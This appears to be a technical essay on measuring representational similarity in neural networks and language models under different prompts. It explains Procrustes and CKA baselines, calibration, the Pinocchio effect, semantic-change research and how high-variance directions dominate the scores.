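An appendix gives the same check for Procrustes alignment. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the distance after rotation to the size of one of the tables, with no fitted scale. It also drifted with width, and calibration brought it to 0, both for Gaussian noise and for noise with more extreme values. The appendix plots the drift without printing numbers, but the Gaussian formula gives a rough estimate. For tables of equal size with $n \leq d$, the score is about $1 - \sqrt{n/(2d)}$, so 128 unrelated items would score 0.50 in 256 dimensions and 0.82 in 2,048.

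The baseline rank correlation between distance matrices stayed near 0 at every width, because it depends on the order of the distances and is unaffected by their all being nearly equal. This makes it useful to report alongside $M^2$ in studies with few items.

Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so their best score tends to be higher by chance, which can make them seem more alike. In a test with unrelated layers, the best CKA score was clearly higher for models with 128 layers than for models with 2.

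To test the highest score across all pairs of layers, a researcher has to repeat the whole search on shuffled data. For each shuffle, the researcher applies the same new order to every layer of one model, computes all the scores and records the highest. The observed maximum must exceed these shuffled maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum is not enough, because it doesn't account for picking the highest of many scores.

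### What survived calibration

Gröger and colleagues used the method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the 2024 proposal that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable. The original evidence included rising similarity between language models and image models. Gröger and colleagues repeated this comparison with 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 model pairs. The table below gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to image models.

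| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (10 per item) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The Procrustes result comes from a smaller set of 48 pairs. Gröger and colleagues conclude that, after calibration, similarity in overall geometry shows no trend with scale. That conclusion is a little strong given correlations of 0.39 and 0.45, but much of the original trend did come from width and from searching through layers.

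The nearest-neighbour score is the share of an item's ten closest items that are the same in both models. For unrelated tables it averages $k/(n-1)$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours and $n$ the number of items, so its baseline here is about 0.01 at any width. The trend in this score remained, but a version of CKA that responds only to very close items was indistinguishable from chance for most pairs of models. The models therefore matched in which items were close, but not in how close they were.

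All 204 pairs remained statistically significant, most with p-values around 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles allow. A language model and an image model can therefore easily align better than the shuffled baseline, even though they differ in data, design and purpose. Representations of the same story under two prompts in the same model will almost always do so too.

### Shuffled pairs and reworded prompts

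Comparing the residual with a shuffled baseline is the right way to test whether a prompt preserved some structure. A residual below that baseline shows that the two conditions are related, but not how much structure survived. A claim that a prompt reorganised concepts needs a rewording baseline, which is the disparity between two phrasings of the same prompt.

Suppose a researcher compares the topic question with the emotion question in two models and gets these invented results:

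| Comparison | $M^2$ in model 1 | $M^2$ in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic question and emotion question | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Two phrasings of the topic question | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Topic question and emotion question, stories shuffled | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both models beat the shuffled baseline by the same margin. In model 1, asking about emotion changed the structure barely more than rephrasing the topic question did, so the change is little evidence of an effect specific to emotion. Only the model 2 results support the claim that the subject of the question reorganised the representations of the stories.

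Both baselines should use the same items, layer and token as the main comparison, since each of these affects the score. The rewordings should also ask for the same kind of answer. "What is the topic?" and "Is the topic work or travel?" are about the same property, but only the second gives a choice of answers, so the model may prepare its answer differently.

One pair of rewordings is not enough, because it might be unusually similar or different. With several phrasings of each question, a researcher can compute the disparity between every pair, then subtract the average for pairs from the same question from the average for pairs from different questions. Randomly reassigning the phrasings to the two questions then shows how large that difference would be if the questions didn't matter.

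This test needs several phrasings of each question. With three of each, the six phrasings can be split into two groups of three in only 10 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.1. Four of each give 35 ways and a minimum of 0.029, and five give 126 ways and a minimum of 0.008. Adding more stories doesn't help here, because the claim is about questions in general and the phrasings are the sample of questions.

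Published Procrustes scores for rewordings of one prompt are hard to find. Hu and colleagues could compute these scores as a baseline from the five sentences in each of their number tasks. Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested whether a fitted map transfers to other texts, but that test does not replace the baseline, because a map between two phrasings of the same question might transfer just as well.

### Irrelevant and random prompts

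A prompt might also change the structure only because it puts extra words before the text. In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy tested this with 20 instructions, five for each of four tasks: detecting toxic comments, judging sentiment, identifying topics and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They compared these with five strings of random words, such as "Spiky hospital aspiring tooth scale?", and with no prompt.

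They expected an instruction relevant to a task to make the right answers easier to read from the vectors. They tested this by training simple classifiers on vectors from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and found no consistent pattern. On toxic comments and film reviews, BERT's vectors generally improved with any prompt, including random words, while GPT-2's got worse. Instructions for an unrelated task sometimes helped, and relevant ones sometimes did harm.

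A second measure, of how well clusters of vectors matched the correct labels, shows how misleading a comparison with no prompt can be. For film reviews in BERT's second-to-last layer, the scores were:

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 88.36 |
| Random words | 88.66 |
| Topic instruction | 88.71 |
| Sentiment instruction | 88.72 |

The sentiment instruction produced a gain of 0.36 points over no prompt, but random words produced a gain of 0.30 points, and an instruction about topic did practically as well as the sentiment instruction. A researcher who compared only the sentiment instruction with no prompt would credit the instruction with the whole gain.

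These models have at most a few hundred million parameters, and none was trained to follow instructions. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy accept that larger models with such training might respond more to relevance, and the reorganisation Cheng and Kriegeskorte found suggests they do. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy also measured how well classes could be told apart, which can stay the same while $M^2$ changes. Their study shows why testing the claim that relevant prompts reorganise concepts requires irrelevant and random prompts of similar length as controls, but it doesn't refute the claim.

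### Prompt words, token position and layer

If a researcher averages over every token in the input, the average includes the instruction's own vectors. In a model that processes text from left to right, these vectors are the same for every item because the instruction comes first, but they shift the averages of short texts more than those of long ones. With a ten-token instruction, the average for a ten-token text moves halfway towards the instruction's average vector, while the average for a 90-token text moves only a tenth of the way. The distances between texts then change unequally, and $M^2$ rises even if the prompt had no effect on the texts' own vectors.

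Leaving the instruction's tokens out of the average prevents this. When Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy did so, their classifiers' performance changed only slightly. They also computed separate vectors for the instruction and the text, then averaged the two with equal weight. This averaging shifts every text by the same amount and halves all distances, so it can't change the shape. As expected, the differences between prompts almost vanished: for one version of BERT, scores on toxic comments ranged from 60.47 to 60.49.

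A longer instruction pushes the text to a later position in the input, which can change the text's vectors regardless of what the instruction means. Giving both prompts the same number of tokens controls for this. If the analysis uses last-token vectors, the input also needs to end with the same words under both prompts, such as "Answer:".

If one prompt contains several items, their order must also match. Yuan (2026), in *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, gave GPT-4o a personality questionnaire while it played American and Chinese-American characters. Measures based on correlations between answers dropped by 42% when the question order didn't match, and recovered to 84% when the order was shared. The study concerns answers, not hidden states, but a Procrustes comparison of items from a shared list could be just as sensitive to order.

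The choice of token can also change the conclusion. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy found that results varied with how they built a single vector from a text, even within one model. BERT adds a special token meant to summarise the input, and its vector usually did worse than the average of the token vectors. A researcher who tries several options should report them all, or choose one before looking at the disparities.

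Suppose a study compares two prompts at each of 32 layers and reports the layer with the largest change. If each layer had a 5% chance of a false positive and the layers were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 81%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5%.

Repeating the whole search also works with a rewording baseline. For each random reassignment of phrasings to questions, the researcher recomputes the difference at every layer and keeps the largest. Alternatively, the researcher can choose the layer using half of the items and report the score from the other half. That score needs a new baseline because, when dimensions far outnumber items, halving the number of items roughly halves the disparity between unrelated vectors.

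## Which concepts and dimensions produce the residual

Even when a residual clearly exceeds both baselines, it doesn't show which concepts changed. The concepts whose two versions remain farthest apart after alignment aren't necessarily the ones that changed, because the fit moves every concept to lower the total distance and can leave some of that distance at concepts that didn't change.

### How one moved concept affects the other three

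Suppose a prompt leaves three of the four concepts at (±2, ±1) where they were and moves only sad travel, from (−2, −1) to (−2, −5). After centring, the squared sizes of the two tables are 20 and 40, and

$$X_A^\top X_B = \begin{pmatrix} 16 & 8 \\ 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N = \sqrt{640} = 25.30, \qquad R = 20 + 40 - 2N = 9.40$$

The best rotation turns the first arrangement by 18.4 degrees. The table shows the squared distance between the two versions of each concept at each stage of the fit.

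| Concept | Before alignment | After centring | After centring and rotation | With a scale factor too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joyful career | 0 | 1 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Sad career | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Joyful travel | 0 | 1 | 2.88 | 3.2 |
| Sad travel | 16 | 9 | 6.03 | 4.0 |
| Total | 16 | 12 | 9.40 | 8.0 |

Without scaling, sad travel accounts for 64% of the residual and joyful travel, which did not move, accounts for 31%. With a fitted scale factor, the shares are 50% and 40%, so the two are hard to tell apart by their share of the residual.

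The spreading happens because squaring penalises one large distance more than several small ones. Matching the three unmoved concepts exactly would leave sad travel 4 away, giving a sum of squared distances of 16. Rotating the whole arrangement slightly reduces that sum to 9.40.

Adding items reduces the error that centring introduces into each item's share of the residual, but it may not reduce the error from rotation. If one of $n$ items moves, centring alone leaves that item with a share of $1 - 1/n$, which is 75% for four items and 99.9% for 1,000. For rotation, suppose two words have vectors of equal length at right angles, and a prompt turns the first word 30 degrees towards the second, which does not move. The best rotation leaves each word 15 degrees from its match, so each carries half of the residual. Adding a thousand other words, all perpendicular to these two, would not change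 that split.

### The Pinocchio effect

Biologists, who align points marked on skulls, leaves or faces, call this spreading the Pinocchio effect. Claes, Daniels and colleagues (2012) illustrate it in *Dysmorphometrics* with a model of a face whose nose grows by 30 mm. Least-squares alignment of the two versions shows differences all over the face, which Claes and colleagues regard as errors because only the nose changed.

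A good objection to this usual reading is that shape consists of the relations between points, so a nose that grows forward from a fixed face produces the same two shapes as a face that shrinks back from a fixed nose. The fit that concentrates the difference in the nose and the fit that spreads it out differ only in position, orientation and size, which shape analysis discards. Neither describes shape more correctly, although people tend to find the concentrated one more natural because it is simpler. *Leaf Morphology, Taxonomy and Geometric Morphometrics* draws the practical conclusion that aligned coordinates capture the overall difference but can't show that it lies mostly at one point.

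Which concepts have large residuals also depends on the method of alignment. Another standard method shifts, rotates and rescales each arrangement so that two chosen points coincide, as *Procrustes-based geometric morphometrics on MRI images* explains. In the example above, a researcher could choose the two travel concepts. They were 2 apart and are now 6 apart, so the fit enlarges the first arrangement by a factor of 3. The career concepts then seem to have moved by 8 and 8.9, and sad travel has no residual even though it is the only concept that moved.

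The objection applies only partly to language models. Representations from two prompts to the same model share a coordinate system because the weights are fixed, whereas two photographs of a skull do not. The raw movement therefore shows a fact about the model that alignment discards, which is that only sad travel moved. In practice, prompts also shift every item, so raw movement rarely singles out one concept as clearly as in this example.

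A researcher who looks only at relations between concepts can't say that one concept changed without making an assumption, usually that most of the others kept their relations. That assumption isn't enough for the two words at right angles. Only the distance between them changed, so no analysis of distances can show which word moved.

### Four ways to locate a change

A resistant fit limits the influence of items that match badly. Under least squares, an item's influence on the fit grows in proportion to its distance, without limit. Claes and colleagues describe alternatives in which the influence falls towards zero at large distances. One of them, the truncated quadratic, squares each distance but caps the result. With a cap of 1 in the example, the capped squares sum to 1 for the fit that matches three concepts exactly and 2.50 for the least-squares fit, so the method selects the exact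 match and assigns the whole difference to sad travel.

The earliest resistant fit in biology used repeated medians. According to Claes and colleagues, it is slow, and its result depends on the initial alignment. *Dysmorphometrics* proposes explicitly estimating which points are outliers while fitting the rest. A simpler option is to use a resistant fit to check a least-squares fit. The fossil ray study *Rostral and body shape analyses reveal cryptic diversity of Late Jurassic batomorphs* compared the two fits on 21 snouts to rule out a Pinocchio effect. A researcher could make the same comparison for representations under two prompts and treat the residuals of individual concepts with caution if the fits disagree.

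Anchors are items that the researcher expects to stay the same. The researcher fits the alignment on these alone and applies it to everything else. Using the three unmoved concepts as anchors recovers the full movement of sad travel, but badly chosen anchors can produce the same kind of error as pinning the two travel concepts did. Anchors also need to span the directions in which the other items vary, because the fit doesn't determine the rotation in directions the anchors don't span. In 4,096 dimensions, this can take thousands of anchors.

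Leaving out one item at a time doesn't require the researcher to pick anchors in advance. The table gives the result of repeating the fit four times.

| Concept left out | Residual of the other three | Squared error for the concept left out |
|---|---|---|
| Joyful career | 8.94 | 0.62 |
| Sad career | 9.17 | 0.37 |
| Joyful travel | 4.21 | 9.31 |
| Sad travel | 0 | 16 |

The middle column shows that sad travel moved, because the other concepts match perfectly only when it is left out. The last column is less reliable. Joyful travel has a large error there because sad travel distorted the fit used to predict it. The method also works less well when several concepts change, because the others still distort the fit when one is left out.

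The fourth method compares pairwise distances without alignment. Of the six distances in the example, only the three that involve sad travel changed. Adding up the changes for each concept would again wrongly attribute some of the change to joyful travel, because each changed distance counts towards both of its concepts. The median works better because it is 0 for each unmoved concept and 2.74 for sad travel. Like a resistant fit, the median depends on most concepts keeping their relations to each other. If a question about emotion rearranges all 1,920 stories, there may be no stable group to measure the rest against.

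### The history of word meanings

Researchers who study how words change meaning have been interpreting individual residuals the longest. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) followed words through up to two centuries of text in English, French, German and Chinese. They trained separate word vectors for each decade. Because training is partly random, vectors from two decades can have the same arrangement in different orientations, so they aligned the decades using orthogonal Procrustes. They interpreted each word's displacement, the cosine distance between its aligned vectors, as a change in meaning.

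To test this interpretation, they examined the ten words with the largest displacements between the 1900s and the 1990s in English fiction. Using vectors from word2vec, a method that learns to predict the words around each word, they judged seven of the ten changes genuine. One was "gay", which came to refer to homosexuality. But "romance" was on the list because some scanned novels included advertisements.

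For a second method that needed alignment, only 40% of the changes were genuine. For a third method, just 10% were genuine, even though it needed no alignment because each of its dimensions stood for a fixed context word. Misalignment was therefore not the only source of false changes. The test was also small, with lists of only ten words, and the researchers judged the words themselves.

In a separate test, Hamilton and colleagues looked at changes in meaning already documented in dictionaries and earlier research, such as "broadcast" moving from sowing seed to radio. They checked whether pairs of words had moved closer together or further apart. In the largest English collection, the word2vec vectors showed the correct direction for every pair. This is good evidence for the vectors, but it doesn't support the alignment, because rotating a decade's vectors doesn't change the similarities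 between them.

Hamilton and colleagues used the displacements to propose two laws: frequent words change more slowly, and words with many senses change faster than others of the same frequency. The first law in particular has another possible explanation. A rare word appears in few sentences, so its vector would differ between two random halves of the same decade's text, even though its meaning can't have changed. This noise could account for some of the apparent speed of rare words. Aligning two such halves would show how much displacement to expect without a change in meaning, much as a rewording baseline does for prompts.

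Later work tried several ways of making displacement more reliable. *An Improved Historical Embedding without Alignment* (2019) notes that Procrustes alignment assumes most words are stable, and describes a method by Yao and colleagues that learns the vectors for all periods together. This method adds a penalty for movement between neighbouring periods:

$$\tau \lVert W^{(t-1)} - W^{(t)} \rVert^2$$

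Here $W^{(t)}$ holds the word vectors for period $t$. If $\tau$ is 0, nothing aligns the periods, and if it is very large, each word has the same vector in every period. The choice of $\tau$ therefore partly determines how much change the researcher finds.

Ordinary Procrustes alignment remained in use. *SChME at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (2020) describes an entry in a competition to detect which words on a list had changed meaning between two periods and to rank them by the size of the change. Most of the entry's features came from vectors aligned this way.

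In *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change*, Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues (2021) called the objective of alignment self-contradicting, because the aim is to bring each word's two vectors together, even when the word's use has changed. Alignment can therefore hide a real change and push the vectors of stable words apart. They also found that personal names dominated the rankings of changed words unless researchers filtered them out, and that the rankings changed when they retrained the vectors with a different random seed.

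Gonen and colleagues' alternative to alignment lists each word's 1,000 nearest neighbours in each collection of text and counts how many appear on both lists. The fewer neighbours the lists share, the more the word's use has probably changed. The lists also help explain the result. In tweets by younger celebrities, the neighbours of "dem" included "dese" and "them", while in tweets by older ones they included "democrats" and "primaries". Gonen and colleagues found that this method ranked words more consistently across repeated training than alignment did. They also judged the words it detected to be better, but they did so by inspecting them by hand, which they admit is somewhat subjective.

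Other researchers kept the alignment and reduced the noise. *Subdiffusive semantic evolution in Indo-European languages* (2022) trained the vectors for each period 80 times, then aligned and averaged the 80 versions before comparing periods. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), a study of Sinhala, fitted the alignment between centuries on 210 anchor words rather than the whole vocabulary.

Prompt comparisons avoid the random-seed noise in this history because the model isn't retrained between prompts, but differences in wording add noise instead. Averaging each concept's vectors over many phrasings of the same question would be the nearest equivalent of the 80 training runs, and comparing two sets of those phrasings would be the equivalent of a random split. If a concept's residual between prompts is no larger than its residual between the two sets, there is no evidence that the concept has changed.

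### Why a few directions dominate the score

How much of the residual each dimension produces depends on which table the fit rotates. In the first example, rotating the first arrangement onto the second puts 95% of the residual on the vertical axis, while rotating the second onto the first puts only 77% there. A breakdown by dimension therefore has to specify which table's dimensions it uses. The residual of each concept is the same whichever table the fit rotates, since a rotation preserves lengths.

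The score also gives much more weight to directions with high variance. To test the practical effect, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, adjusted tables of random numbers step by step to raise their similarity to recordings from the brains of monkeys. During this process, they trained decoders to read information about the task from the adjusted numbers, such as whether the animal was attending to colour or to motion. They noted the score at which decoding accuracy had risen 90% of the way from chance to its level on the real recordings.

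Their Procrustes score runs from 0 to 1 and equals $1 - 2\theta/\pi$, where $\theta = \arccos s$. A score of about 0.5 was enough to retain nearly all the task information in one set of recordings, but another set required more than 0.8. These scores correspond to disparities of about 0.50 and 0.10, so a disparity of 0.3 could accompany nearly complete task information in one dataset and a serious loss in the other. CKA was even less informative, because the adjusted data for the second dataset reached a CKA close to 1 but never matched the real recordings in decoding.

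Cloos and colleagues explain the difference by working out what happens when noise of equal variance replaces the items' positions along a single direction. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$ and the noise replaces direction $k$, then for a large number of items

$$s \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i \lambda_i}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

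Suppose one direction holds half of the variance and ten others hold 5% each.

| Direction replaced by noise | $s$ | $M^2$ | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main one | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| One of the ten | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

In one of the monkey datasets, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse. Neither score depends on what a direction means. When Cloos and colleagues replaced the recordings with random numbers that had the same variances, their optimisation captured each direction at almost the same score as before. They acknowledge that the order in which it captured the directions may reflect the optimisation method as well as the scores.

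*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) gives an example of this dominance in trained networks. Removing the direction with the most variance reduced CKA with the original representation to 0.27. By the standard CKA formula, that direction accounts for 93% of the sum of squared variances, but it needn't hold most of the total variance. If the remaining variance were spread evenly over 100 other directions, the top direction would need only 26% of the total to produce this result.

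An outlier dimension, a coordinate with far more variance than the others, would be a more extreme case. If one of 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates has a standard deviation 100 times that of each of the others, it holds 71% of the total variance. With enough items to rule out chance alignment, a prompt that scrambled only this coordinate would produce a disparity of 0.92, while one that scrambled the other 4,095 would produce a disparity of 0.50 and leave CKA above 0.999. Researchers can check whether a few coordinates dominate the score by reporting the share of variance in the highest-variance coordinates and recalculating the score without them. If the score changes a lot, the original mainly described those coordinates. Researchers shouldn't discard them altogether, though, because the model may use them.

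### Finding small features

A feature can disappear with almost no effect on the total. Suppose topic is much stronger than before, so the four concepts are at (±10, ±1), and a prompt swaps the two travel concepts. Mood is then unrelated across the two prompts, but $M^2$ is only 0.02, CKA is 0.9999 and every concept keeps its nearest neighbour. A slight rewording could easily produce a disparity of that size.

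The residual in this example is 8, which is 2% of the table's squared size (404) but twice the squared size of the mood axis (4). Unrelated mood positions would give the same residual on average, so this small residual represents a complete loss of agreement about mood. The loss is obvious if the researcher knows to measure mood separately.

Whitening, the step in canonical correlation analysis that equalises variance in all directions, can reveal a small feature that the researcher didn't anticipate. In the example, whitening raises the disparity from 0.02 to 0.75.

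Whitening enlarges noise as much as meaning, and with few items it can erase every difference. Suppose each table also has a third direction with tiny variance, perhaps from rounding errors. Four centred points that span three directions always become a regular tetrahedron after whitening, whatever their original shape, so the disparity drops from 0.75 to 0. Researchers can avoid this by whitening only a preset number of directions, much smaller than the number of items, and comparing the result with a shuffled baseline. They may still leave out the feature they are looking for if its variance is too small. Partial whitening, as in the family of metrics described by Williams and colleagues, is a compromise between these two problems.

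Comparing nearest neighbours needs no alignment, gives each concept its own score, and keeps a few very long distances from dominating the result. In Gröger and colleagues' comparison of models, it was also the measure whose trend remained after calibration. Its main weakness is that it misses any change in distance that leaves the order of neighbours the same. Large directions also dominate the result, because they determine most of the distances.

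With few items, comparing neighbour lists can also suggest that the wrong concept moved. When sad travel moves to (−2, −5), its two nearest neighbours are still joyful travel and sad career, so its overlap is perfect. But joyful travel and sad career, which didn't move, have imperfect overlap because each loses sad travel from its own list of two and gains a career or travel concept in its place.

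This problem shrinks as the lists get longer. If one word moves, its own list can change completely, but it can change at most one entry on any other word's list, by joining or leaving it. On lists of 1,000 neighbours, a single entry hardly matters. Neighbour overlap therefore suits a vocabulary of many thousands of words, but it gives little information about nine numbers.
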